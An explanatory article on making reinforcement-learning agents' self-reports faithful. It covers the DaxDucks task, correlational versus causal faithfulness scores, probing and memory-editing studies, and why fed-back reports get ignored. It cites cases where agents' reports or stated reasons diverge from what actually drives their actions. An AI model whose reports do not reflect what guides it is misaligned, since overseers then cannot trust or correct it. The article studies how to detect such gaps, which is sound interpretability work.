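# Training a Reinforcement-Learning Agent to Report Its Own Internal State Faithfully

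## The agent, its memory and the report it is asked to give

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Modern agents are neural networks, which store what they learn in training in their weights and what they have picked up in the last few minutes in their memory. This memory is a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that people cannot read. One way to make its contents understandable is to have the agent output, alongside its actions, a report in words or symbols of what it currently takes to be true.

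A report of this kind is useful only if it describes what actually guides the agent's behaviour, a property researchers call faithfulness. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because a network can describe its memory correctly in one branch and choose its actions in another. *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) proposes training the agent to depend on its own report.

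The proposal to train an agent to report its own internal state belongs to explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and separates intrinsic explanations, where the agent's decision rule has a readable form such as a decision tree, from post-hoc explanations, which people produce after training. An agent that learns to report on itself falls between the two, because its decision rule is still an opaque network, but the report is part of the running agent and training can shape both together.

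### An agent that sees part of its world

In the simplest RL problems, the agent sees the full state of its environment at every step. A rule called the policy gives the probability of each action in that state, and learning adjusts the policy to increase total reward over time. In most realistic problems, the agent instead receives an observation, which is a partial and sometimes noisy view of the state. A robot in one room, for example, cannot see into the next. Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

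A single observation is then a poor basis for action, and the agent has to draw on its history. The exact way to do so is to maintain a belief: a probability for every state the environment could be in, given everything the agent has seen and done. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, set out the standard update. If b(s) is the old belief, and the agent takes action a and then observes o′, the new belief is

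b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here T is the probability that the action moves the environment from state s to state s′, and O is the probability of the observation in state s′. The sum uses the old belief to predict the probability of each state after the action, and multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states that fit what the agent has just seen. An agent with this belief can discard its history, since the belief contains everything it needs to act optimally. However, the update requires T and O, which a learning agent does not know, and it is usually infeasible to compute when there are many states.

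In practice engineers give the agent a memory and let training decide what goes into it. Two equations describe the arrangement:

m_(t+1) = f(x_(t+1), m_t)

π_t = h(m_t)

At step t the agent has an internal state m_t. When the next observation x_(t+1) arrives, the update function f combines it with m_t to form m_(t+1). The function h turns the internal state into π_t, the probabilities of the possible actions. Training adjusts the weights in f and h to increase reward. In many agents f is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and m_t is a vector of fixed length. In a transformer, m_t is a growing list of encoded past observations. The past can affect the agent's actions only through m_t in both cases.

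Something like a belief tends to form in m_t during training, though nobody programs it in. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks on small problems where they could compute the correct belief or approximate it closely. They then estimated the mutual information between that belief and the network's memory, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. During training, it rose for the parts of the state that mattered to reward and fell for the rest. Networks with higher mutual information also earned more reward. It is therefore reasonable to say that an agent "believes" something about its surroundings, provided this means only that its memory carries such information.

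### The DaxDucks task

Roy and colleagues tested their method on a task called DaxDucks, set in a simulated 3D building of five rooms, one in the middle and four around it, each with its own wall colour. The agent receives a first-person image and a line of text. It acts by setting four continuous values that control how it moves across the floor and where it looks.

Four identical ducks stand in the four outer rooms. Each has one of four invented names, or tags: "dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" and "plork". A trial begins with the agent in the middle room, facing a random direction, and an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai." in the text channel. To learn a duck's tag, the agent must enter its room and turn until the duck is in the centre of its view. The text channel then adds a line such as "This is a kleeg." Walking into any duck ends the trial, and the environment gives the agent a reward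 if it was the right duck. The environment then returns the agent to the middle room and issues a new random instruction. The ducks usually keep their tags between trials, but with probability 0.1 the environment reshuffles all four. An episode lasts 5,000 steps, regardless of the number of trials.

The rules reward memory because the ducks look the same, the instruction specifies a tag but never a room, and time spent searching leaves less time for later trials. An agent without memory would have to search the outer rooms again on every trial, while one that remembers can walk straight to the right duck. Trained agents collected about 200 units of reward per episode, or one unit every 25 steps.

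Because of the reshuffling, the agent needs a belief about where the tags are, not just a stored fact. Suppose it has just collected the gavagai in the green room, and that a reshuffle makes every arrangement of the tags equally likely. When the next trial starts, the gavagai is still in the green room with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × ¼ = 0.925, and in each of the other outer rooms with probability 0.025. If the instruction is again to collect a gavagai, the agent should go to the green room and look before it touches anything. Reading "This is a gavagai." there raises the probability that no reshuffle happened to 0.9 / 0.925, about 0.97, so the agent can also be more confident about where it remembers the other three tags being. Reading "This is a kleeg." proves that the tags have moved. The gavagai is then equally likely to be in any of the three remaining rooms, and the agent's memory of where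 the dax and the plork were is no longer useful.

DaxDucks is easy by design. *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* (Hill, Tieleman and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier DeepMind task, also set in a 3D room, in which the agent heard a nonsense name once for each of several objects and then had to pick up the one named. With three objects, an agent with a plain LSTM memory scored 33%, the same as random choice. The best designs, which paired words with images in memory and also learned to reconstruct their inputs, reached 98%. In DaxDucks the agent only has to link four words to four fixed places, and an ordinary LSTM with 512 units can do this. This matters because a researcher would learn very little from a bad report by an agent that could not do the task.

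### The report and the labels that ground it

To obtain a report, the designer adds a network g, the decoder, which takes the internal state as its input:

q(z_t) = g(m_t), with z_t drawn at random from q(z_t)

The agent draws its report, z_t, from q(z_t), a probability distribution over possible reports. The agent's self-model is the part that produces reports about the agent. In this simplest design, the self-model consists only of the decoder.

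Decoders can be very small. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained linear probes, the simplest kind of decoder, to predict from the agent's memory whether it would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. A probe with 160 parameters did this far better than a similar probe that was given only the board.

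Without grounding, a network could use the word "green" for anything. To ground the reports, the designer supplies labels of known meaning, written ẑ_t, during training and adjusts the decoder until its reports match them. In DaxDucks the simulator provides these labels, because it holds the true position of every tag. The labels describe the world rather than the agent's belief about it, but the report still expresses something close to a belief because the decoder has access to the world only through m_t. The usual training loss favours high probability on the correct label, so the decoder does best by giving each room the probability that the memory supports. In the example above, that would be 0.925 for the green room at the start of a new trial.

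Roy and colleagues tried two forms of report. The first consists of four one-hot vectors, one per tag. A one-hot vector is a row of zeros with a single 1, whose position here stands for a room. With red, green, blue and yellow as illustrative colours, a full report might look like this:

| Tag | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dax | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gavagai | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
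| kleeg | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| plork | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent draws each row independently, so a report can place two tags in the same room. This hardly matters when the agent knows where the tags are. But if it has no idea, and every room has probability ¼ for every tag, only 24 of the 256 possible reports (about 9%) put the four tags in different rooms.

The other form is a sentence with a fixed pattern, such as "The gavagai is in the green room." It covers only the tag in the current instruction, not the other three. A second LSTM generates it word by word. To recover a probability for each room, Roy and colleagues computed how likely the agent was to produce each of the four possible sentences and scaled the four values to sum to 1.

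### Two meanings of "faithful"

A grounded report can be correct about the ducks and still misdescribe the agent. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished a plausible explanation, which convinces people, from a faithful one, which reflects how the system reached its decision. They argued that human-written labels cannot measure faithfulness, because such labels record what the system ought to do. They also found no agreed definition of faithfulness and recommended treating it as a matter of degree.

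Roy and colleagues settled on two definitions, each with its own score. Correlational faithfulness is the degree to which the agent's behaviour agrees with its report when nobody interferes. In DaxDucks they took every moment at which the agent was in the middle room, noted which outer room r it visited next, and looked up the probability that the report had given to that room for the instructed tag τ:

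correlational score = average of q(z_t^τ = r)

The score does not depend on whether the tag was really in room r. If the instruction is to collect a gavagai, the report gives the green room 0.925 and the agent goes to the green room, that moment scores 0.925, even if a reshuffle has put a plork there. The score also penalises honest uncertainty. An agent that has just discovered a reshuffle, and correctly spreads its report evenly over three rooms, scores a third whichever of them it goes to.

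Causal faithfulness is the degree to which behaviour follows a report that someone has replaced. At the start of each trial the experimenters overwrote the agent's report with a new one, z′, which placed the instructed tag in a randomly chosen room r′. They then counted how often the agent went there:

causal score = probability that the next room is r′, given that the experimenter has set the report to "τ is in r′"

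Suppose the agent remembers that the gavagai is in the green room, and the experimenter changes its report to "The gavagai is in the blue room." A causally faithful agent will walk to the blue room, so if the agent walks to the green room, it was not using its report.

An agent can have a high correlational score and a causal score no better than chance. This happens when its memory is excellent and its decoder reads that memory accurately, but its policy never receives the report. The agent remembers the gavagai in the green room, reports the green room with probability 0.925, and goes there, so its correlational score is high. When the experimenter replaces the reported room with one drawn at random from the four, the agent still goes to the green room, which matches the substituted room one time in four. Its causal score is therefore 25%, the same as if its reports were noise. The report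 and the action agreed in the first test because the memory produced both, and a person who watched the undisturbed agent for a thousand trials could not tell that the report had no effect on the action.

Research on language models uses similar definitions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, which is close to the correlational definition. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) changes the information that should decide an action and checks whether the action changes with it. This is close to the causal definition, except that Jia also subtracts the rate at which actions change in response to irrelevant cues. The DaxDucks causal score has no such correction, so it cannot distinguish an agent that responds to the meaning of its report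 from one that would respond as readily to other things.

### What a self-model is for

If an agent had a trustworthy self-model, a person could ask it what it takes to be true, predict what it will do next, and correct it by editing the report. Causal faithfulness also lets a person check the agent while it runs, by changing the report and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match. Roy and colleagues consider this check most useful when the agent's situation differs from those in training, because past agreement between report and behaviour is then weak evidence.

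They set five aims for any method that explains an AI system. It should be grounded, so that its terms mean what people take them to mean. It should be flexible, able to produce explanations in many forms, from categories to graphs to sentences. It should be minimally interfering, with little effect on how the system trains and performs; methods that hurt performance, they argue, will not find users. It should be scalable to networks of any size. And it should be faithful, ideally to the causal standard. In 2022 they judged the existing approaches against these aims roughly as follows:

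| Approach | Aims it serves | Aims it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Take the network's internal state as its own explanation | minimally interfering, scalable, faithful | grounded, flexible |
| Score how much each input contributed to the output | minimally interfering, often scalable | flexible; in some cases faithful |
| Build the network around readable intermediate steps | grounded, faithful | minimally interfering; partly flexible and scalable |
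| Reverse-engineer the trained network by hand | minimally interfering, at best faithful | scalable, grounded, flexible |
| Train a decoder on the internal state | grounded, flexible, scalable, minimally interfering | faithful |

Jacovi and Goldberg would dispute one entry, because they think a claim that a network is interpretable by construction should be tested like any other. They point to attention weights, which researchers took to be faithful explanations until later work cast doubt on this.

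Faithfulness is easy to achieve only in the first row, where nothing is translated and so there is nothing for a person to read. When people choose the form of the explanation, it differs from the form in which the agent stores its information, so a translation is needed. A causal test needs one translation from memory to report, so that people can read it, and another from an altered report back to memory, so that the alteration can take effect. Writing either translation by hand does not scale, so the agent has to learn both, and the translation back to memory changes the system that the method was supposed to leave alone. A decoder learns only the translation from memory to report.

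## Why a decoder that only reads the memory cannot be causally faithful

An ordinary decoder has two faults. Nothing in the agent depends on the report, so replacing the report cannot change what the agent does. The decoder also learns from labels that describe the world, so it extracts any information about the world that the memory contains, whether or not the policy uses it. A larger decoder or more training data would not fix either fault.

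### No path from the report to the action

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the one is an input to the other. An agent with an ordinary decoder has these arrows:

- from m_t and x_(t+1) to m_(t+1), through the update function f
- from m_t to π_t, through the policy h, and from π_t to the action a_t
- from m_t to the report z_t, through the decoder g
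- from a_t and the state of the environment to the next observation x_(t+1)

The memory has an arrow to the action and another to the report. No arrow leaves the report.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and, as *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) stresses, leaves the variable's own causes as they were. Suppose an experimenter sets z_t to z′. The memory m_t is a cause of the report, so it stays the same, and so does π_t = h(m_t). The environment receives only the action, so the next observation has the same distribution as before. The next memory depends on that observation and on m_t, so its distribution is also unchanged, and the argument repeats at every later step. For every possible z′,

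P(a_t, a_(t+1), … | z_t set to z′) = P(a_t, a_(t+1), …)

The causal score of 25% in the earlier DaxDucks example therefore had nothing to do with how good that agent's memory was. Let p(r) be the probability that an agent next visits outer room r, so that the four values sum to 1. Because the injected room is random and has no effect on the agent,

match rate = Σ_r ¼ × p(r) = ¼ × Σ_r p(r) = ¼

The expected score does not depend on the agent's policy. It is the same for an expert agent, an agent that wanders at random and an agent that always walks to the green room. This holds only because the experimenters choose the injected room at random. If they always injected the room that held the tag, a competent agent would go there anyway and score close to 100% without using the report. Roy and colleagues therefore call causal faithfulness "structurally impossible" for an ordinary decoder.

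### What the decoder learns to report

The missing path would matter less if the report at least described the information behind the action. The training loss does not ask for this. Take one particular memory m, and let P(ẑ | m) be the distribution of correct labels across all the occasions on which the agent has that memory. If the decoder outputs the distribution q, its average loss is

−Σ_ẑ P(ẑ | m) log q(ẑ) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ q)

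The entropy H(P) measures how uncertain the label remains once m is known, and the decoder cannot change it. The term KL(P ‖ q) measures how far q is from P. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals P, so with enough data and capacity the decoder converges on P(ẑ | m). This is the best inference about the world that anyone could draw from the memory, but the policy h does not appear in the formula.

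A toy memory shows how the two can come apart. It has two units, u and v, and each stores a room for the gavagai. The policy reads u and ignores v. Suppose that v is always correct and that u is correct on 80% of trials. A decoder could read either unit:

| Unit the decoder reads | Reports that are true | Reports that match where the agent goes |
|---|---|---|
| u | 80% | 100% |
| v | 100% | 80% |

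Training on true labels favours the decoder that reads v, even though it describes the agent less well. In 20% of trials, this agent reports the right room but walks to a wrong one.

If u and v always agreed during training, both decoders would have perfect scores, and observation alone could not reveal which unit a decoder read. The difference would appear only when something made the two units disagree, such as an unfamiliar environment.

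An agent that ignores an accurate unit in its memory loses reward, so reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards using that unit. But the mutual information that Lambrechts and colleagues measured cannot confirm that the policy does so, because it would be just as high if the policy never read the unit.

### Training the decoder can change the agent

Training a decoder can alter the agent, but this does not mean that the decoder must affect behaviour. Networks learn by following a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each weight to reduce the loss. The decoder's loss depends on m_t, which depends on the weights of the update function f, so the gradient can pass back through the memory and change f. If the designer stops the gradient at the decoder, the agent learns exactly as it would without a decoder. Roy and colleagues note that designers often let the gradient through because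 it helps the agent form a useful memory.

In that case the labels do influence behaviour, but only during training, through the weights. When the agent runs, f still receives x_(t+1) and m_t but not z_t. The causal graph is the same as before, and the match rate is still 25%. An agent trained with a decoder may well behave differently from one trained without it, but that difference shows the effect of training with the decoder. Testing the effect of the report requires giving a single trained agent two different reports and comparing its behaviour.

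Letting the decoder's gradient through can even widen the gap between report and behaviour. In the toy memory, the decoder's loss would train f to keep v accurate although the policy never reads v, so the memory would hold information only to make the report correct.

### Information that is present but unused

Roy and colleagues describe the weakness of decoders by distinguishing information that is present in a network from information that the network uses. They took this distinction from research on language, where probes had become a popular way to study what networks have learned.

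In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense. Because the tense never varied, it carried no information about the answer. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences from these networks 78% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did about as well on networks trained on an equal number of sentences in mixed tenses.

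Much of this information came from word vectors trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy fell to between 61% and 63%, but it was still almost the same whether or not tense could help with the task. They also trained networks to compare the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of this information. The agent's LSTM in DaxDucks is far larger than it needs to be to store the places of four tags, so it too has plenty of room for information the task doesn't require.

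A direct way to find out whether a network uses a property is to remove it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's final layer, deleted the directions that the classifier relied on, and repeated this until no new classifier could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from what was left. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. In the version of the test where the words were visible in the input, BERT predicted 94% of them correctly before any deletion.

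| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
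| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, but BERT predicted words just as well without this information. Removing the coarse part of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 percentage points. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to settle whether the two are related in general, and the top row is weak evidence because deleting random directions did nearly as much harm. The method also removes only information that a linear classifier can find.

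The result for phrases applies only to the last layer. When the researchers hid the words and removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers, predictions did get worse, so BERT appears to use the information earlier and still carry it in the last layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls this "leftover" information. A decoder on the last layer would report phrase boundaries quite accurately even though they no longer affected BERT's predictions.

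The same limit applies to studies of game-playing agents. In *Probing for consciousness in machines*, Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2025) trained agents with LSTM memories to find a staircase in rooms from the computer game NetHack. In one experiment, an agent saw only the 3×3 block of squares around it, and the researchers left out positions next to the walls so that the current view could not reveal the agent's location. Probes on the memory recovered each coordinate 28% to 60% of the time, depending on the room and the probe, compared with 7.7% by chance.

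Immertreu and colleagues conclude that the agents had formed rudimentary models of the world and of themselves. They use "a model of itself" to mean an internal representation of the agent's own condition, such as its position, and not a part that produces reports. The probes are good evidence that the memory contained the position, but they don't show whether the agents used it to steer. The researchers proposed testing this in future work by altering the relevant activations. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) ran a test of this kind on networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and visual puzzles. Many features of the puzzles were easy to decode, but deleting the directions that the probes had found showed that those directions had no special importance for the networks' computation.

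### Correct reports and wrong actions

Language models that act in an environment allow a closer comparison, because researchers can both decode their activations and question them. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b move through a text grid, where it had to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. They analysed 3,194 decisions. Before the model wrote out any reasoning, probes identified with 100% accuracy whether it held the key and whether the door was open. The probes identified its exact square only 34.8% of the time, but were within one square 95.5% of the time.

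To compare such a decoded belief with the model's action, Okcu and colleagues defined a belief–action gap. Let q be the decoded belief over states s, T(s, a) the state that action a leads to, and V the value that the model seems to place on each state, estimated from its own choices. For the chosen action a,

R = max_a′ E_q[V(T(s, a′))] − E_q[V(T(s, a))]

where E_q is the average over the states that the belief allows. The gap is zero when the chosen action is the best one given the decoded belief. It averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to act at once, and 0.268 when it reasoned first. Over the same interval the probes became less accurate. Their accuracy on the exact square fell to 13.1%, and on the key and the door to about 89%. So the actions came to fit the decoded belief better while the belief itself became harder to decode, which is a problem for anyone who takes a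 decoder's accuracy as a sign of its faithfulness. The size of the change is uncertain, however. It depends on two separately fitted estimates of V, which predicted only 29.2% and 45.2% of the model's actions on new states, with four actions to choose from.

In three further cases the model walked into a wall, but when the researchers asked about the same position in a separate run, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Because the run was separate, the answer could not affect the action, just as an ordinary decoder's output cannot. The answer may also have depended on information the model did not use when it chose the action. Three cases are too few to show how common this is, but they show that the model can answer correctly and still act against its answer.

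Finding that a model's stated reasons have become more accurate also does little to show that they are causally faithful. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had the language model Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation, write out its reasoning and decide whether to speak or stay silent. Each conversation had a known reason to speak built into it, such as a factual error or a missing piece of data. The model's stated reason matched the known one at a rate of 0.378 before reinforcement learning. Training with a reward for correct decisions raised this to 0.425, and a reward that also favoured dependence on the reasoning raised it to 0.474.

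This would be a gain in faithfulness only if the stated reasons were the ones that guided the decision. Some evidence for that came from probes at the end of the reasoning, whose outputs matched the stated reason more closely than the correct one. But by that point the model's activations also encode the text it has just written, so the probes may only have recovered that text. When Mendi and Bent probed the model before it began to reason, the match largely disappeared.

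Unlike an ordinary decoder's report, the written reasoning can affect the decision, because the model reads it before deciding. A separate test found that its content had a modest effect. The rise in agreement with the correct reason, from 0.378 to 0.474, is not evidence of this effect, because agreement would also rise if the model had only learned to name better reasons.

### Editing the memory instead of the report

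The best defence of decoders is to apply the causal test to the memory instead of the report. If the memory drives both the report and the action, an experimenter can change the memory in the direction that the decoder associates with a different report and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

Bush and colleagues did this with their Sokoban agent. Their linear probes score each possible answer k by multiplying the memory for one square of the board with a learned vector w_k. Adding the same vector to the memory therefore raises the score of that answer:

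m′_(x,y) = m_(x,y) + w_k

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, in which the agent normally took the short route. They then added the vector for "the agent will never step here" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of its three layers they edited. Random vectors of similar size achieved this in 28% to 34% of cases. In levels where the agent had to push a box the long way round, the edits succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases and random vectors in 4% to 32%. Each figure comes from 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. Results for the random vectors varied widely between repetitions, so the clearest comparison is the box test in the third layer, where the edits succeeded in 81% of cases and random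 vectors in 4%.

This is strong evidence that the Sokoban agent uses the information the probes decode. The same test would expose the bad decoder in the toy memory, since editing v would change the report but not the agent's route. There is also reason to trust this kind of edit more than the deletions in amnesic probing. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found that replacing one value with another was more complete and more reliable than removing the information, although every method it compared had a tradeoff between changing the target completely and leaving other information intact.

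An edit can still change a network's output through a mechanism the network never uses on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a small network with one unit that varies with the input but connects to nothing, and another that connects to the output but never varies. Editing both units along a single direction transfers the variation to the connected unit and changes the output. One safeguard is to check whether editing a single direction has a larger effect than replacing the entire layer with its values from another real input. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a language-model experiment in which editing one direction reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 46.7%, while replacing the whole layer gave −8% on the same measure. Researchers disagree about whether such effects can be meaningful.

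A failed edit is inconclusive too. Okcu and colleagues could predict from their model's activations how firmly it had settled on an action, but pushing those activations towards a particular action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. Replacing the activations for the last 12 words or word fragments of reasoning worked in at most 20.8% of cases. They concluded only that their edits gave little control over the action, not that the model didn't use the information.

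Even a fully successful edit to the memory validates only the representation there and does not show that the report affects the agent's actions. If Bush and colleagues had switched off the probes' output while the agent played, it would have made exactly the same moves. They edited the memory by hand, and the memory affects both the report and the action, so a new report and a new route are both effects of the same edit. Their result supports reading the probe's output as a description of the agent's plan, at least in levels like those they tested, but it does not let a user check a particular report by changing it.

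That check requires translating the report back into memory. A linear probe provides this translation automatically, because the same vector can be used to read the memory and to write to it. The decoders in DaxDucks do not, since one is a network with a hidden layer and the other is an LSTM that writes sentences. Many different memories produce the sentence "The gavagai is in the green room," and they differ in what they encode about the other tags and the agent's location. If the user changes "green" to "blue", many memories fit the new sentence, and the edit doesn't determine which one the agent should now have. The agent could learn to determine this itself if it received its report as an input and training gave it a reason to use that input.

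## Why an agent ignores its own report when it is fed back

Giving the agent its own report as an input takes only a small change to the update function. Roy and colleagues call the result a re-routed decoder. The agent draws its report z_t as before, and at the next step f receives that report together with the new observation:

m_(t+1) = f([x_(t+1), z_t], m_t)

The square brackets mean that the designer joins the two inputs into one longer list of numbers. In the causal graph, this adds an arrow from the report to the next memory, which completes a path to the next action:

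z_t → m_(t+1) → π_(t+1) → a_(t+1)

Replacing the report can now change what the agent does one step later, so causal faithfulness is possible, but nothing in the training requires it. The labels train g to produce correct reports, and reward trains f and h to produce good actions. Neither signal depends on whether f uses z_t. If f learns to multiply z_t by zero, the agent behaves exactly as it would with an ordinary decoder. In DaxDucks the re-routed agent came close to this, with a causal score barely above chance. It could ignore the report without losing reward because the report contained only what its memory already held.

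### The report adds no information to the memory

Let W stand for the state of the world, including where the tags are. To produce a report, the agent computes q(z_t) = g(m_t) and draws from it at random. The draw depends on the memory and on a random number that has nothing to do with W. For a given memory, each report therefore has the same probability whatever the state of the world:

P(z_t | m_t, W) = P(z_t | m_t)

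It follows that the report and the world share no information beyond what the memory already contains:

I(z_t; W | m_t) = H(z_t | m_t) − H(z_t | m_t, W) = 0

Here I is mutual information and H is entropy. The two entropies are equal because the two distributions are equal. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of belief: P(W | m_t, z_t) = P(W | m_t). The next observation doesn't change this, because it depends on the world and the agent's action, neither of which depends on the random number used to produce the report.

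The function f receives the report z_t and the memory m_t at the same step, before f has overwritten any of the memory. The agent has therefore forgotten nothing since producing the report that the report could help it recover.

### Following a sampled report costs reward

Suppose the agent is instructed to collect a gavagai, and its memory supports a probability of 0.7 that the gavagai is in the green room and 0.1 for each of the other three rooms. If these probabilities are calibrated, an agent that acts on its memory goes to the green room and finds the gavagai there 70% of the time.

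An agent that obeys its report goes to whichever room the report names. It is right only when the random draw happens to match the true location:

0.7 × 0.7 + 3 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52

Obeying the report lowers the success rate from 70% to 52%. If the agent obeys with probability λ and otherwise uses its memory, it succeeds with probability 0.70 − 0.18λ. Any increase in λ lowers the expected reward, so reinforcement learning pushes λ towards zero.

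The same holds for other beliefs. If p_i is the probability of room i, obeying the report succeeds with probability Σ p_i², which is never more than the largest p_i, the success rate of choosing the most likely room. In the earlier example, where the agent gave the green room 0.925 at the start of a new trial, obeying would succeed 85.75% of the time. The two strategies do equally well only when the agent is certain, or when it considers several rooms equally likely and has ruled out the rest. In those cases, reward favors neither using the report nor avoiding it.

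In DaxDucks, an agent that enters the wrong room loses time but doesn't fail the trial, because it can read the tag before it touches the duck. But the agent draws a new report at every step. With the belief above, two reports in a row name different rooms 48% of the time, so an agent that followed each report would keep changing direction.

A designer could remove this penalty by feeding back the most likely room, or the whole distribution q(z_t), instead of a random draw. An agent that followed the most likely room would be right 70% of the time, the same as one that used its memory, so training still wouldn't favour using the report.

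The example also explains why an agent trained this way fails the causal test. In 30% of draws its report names a room other than green, but the gavagai is still in the green room with probability 0.7. Training therefore includes many conflicts between report and memory, and in all of them memory is the better predictor of where the gavagai is. The agent learns to disregard the report in these conflicts, so it also disregards a false report from an experimenter, which looks the same to it. An agent that was almost always certain would rarely encounter such conflicts, so its training would do little to determine how it responded to a false report.

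### When a redundant report can still help

The argument so far concerns information and leaves out computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, explain the difference with an encrypted message. In principle, the encrypted text contains everything that the original does, because a reader with unlimited computing power could break the code. A program with ordinary resources can learn a great deal from the original and almost nothing from the encrypted version. They measure how useful an input X is for predicting Y as

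I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

V is the set of predictors that a reader can run. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss any of them can achieve when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest without X. If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information, which processing X can never increase. If V is limited, processing X can increase I_V, as decryption does.

A report can therefore help if the decoder computes something that the rest of the agent could not compute in one pass. A language model's written reasoning may be a report of this kind. DaxDucks requires little such computation. The decoder for one-hot reports and the policy are both small networks with a hidden layer, and both read the same memory, so the policy can probably learn to extract whatever the decoder can.

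Xu and colleagues also require that the predictors in V be able to ignore X, and they note that many models can do this by setting some weights to zero. This guarantees that an extra input never makes the best possible prediction worse. It also means that a network can ignore an input that doesn't help without predicting any worse.

A report might also help for only part of training. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, studied agents that can take "thought actions", which change the agent's internal state but don't affect the world or the reward. They proved that an optimal policy never takes a thought action, because these actions only delay reward. Training can still favour one for a while, but only if the agent's current policy would earn more from the new internal state than from the old one.

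In one example, an agent walks a corridor of ten positions with a reward at one end. It starts in an internal condition in which its policy walks the wrong way, and a thought action switches it to a second condition in which its policy already walks the right way. After one round of improvement, the agent learns to switch and then walk to the reward. After four rounds it skips the switch when near the reward, and after ten rounds it never switches.

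Unlike a thought action, a fed-back report takes no extra time, so the argument about delay does not apply. But the condition for learning to use it is similar. Early in training, the decoder may have learned from its labels to find the tags in memory while the policy still cannot. The report would then be worth following, but only until the policy learned to find the tags itself.

### Messages that correlate with actions but change nothing

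Roy and colleagues describe the re-routed report as a message the agent sends to itself. The sender and the receiver share one memory, so the receiver has nothing to learn from the message. Researchers who train several agents to communicate had already encountered a similar problem.

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguished two properties of communicating agents. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message from another agent makes it behave differently than a blank message would. If the message is the agent's own report, a high correlational score indicates signalling. Causal faithfulness requires both listening and the right response. An agent that went to the blue room whenever its report named the green one would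 be listening, but it would not be causally faithful.

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games in which both agents act at the same time and a payoff matrix determines their rewards. The researchers drew new random payoffs for every round. Both agents saw all the payoffs, and each sent the other a symbol before acting. Lowe and colleagues measured speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. The table gives the results for games with two, four and eight actions per agent.

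| Training set-up | 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The correlation was 0.016 or lower for random messages, so the agents in normal training appeared to be announcing their plans. But it was just as strong as in normal training when the researchers replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent received it, so that the messages could not have affected anyone.

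The correlation arises because each agent had a single network whose last hidden layer fed both the action output and the message output. To choose well, the network must arrange that layer so that a linear function can separate situations that call for different actions. The message output is another linear function of the same layer, so even with random weights it tends to produce different messages in situations that call for different actions. This explains why leaving the message output untrained made little difference, and why the correlation nearly vanished in the 2×2 and 8×8 games when messages had their own network.

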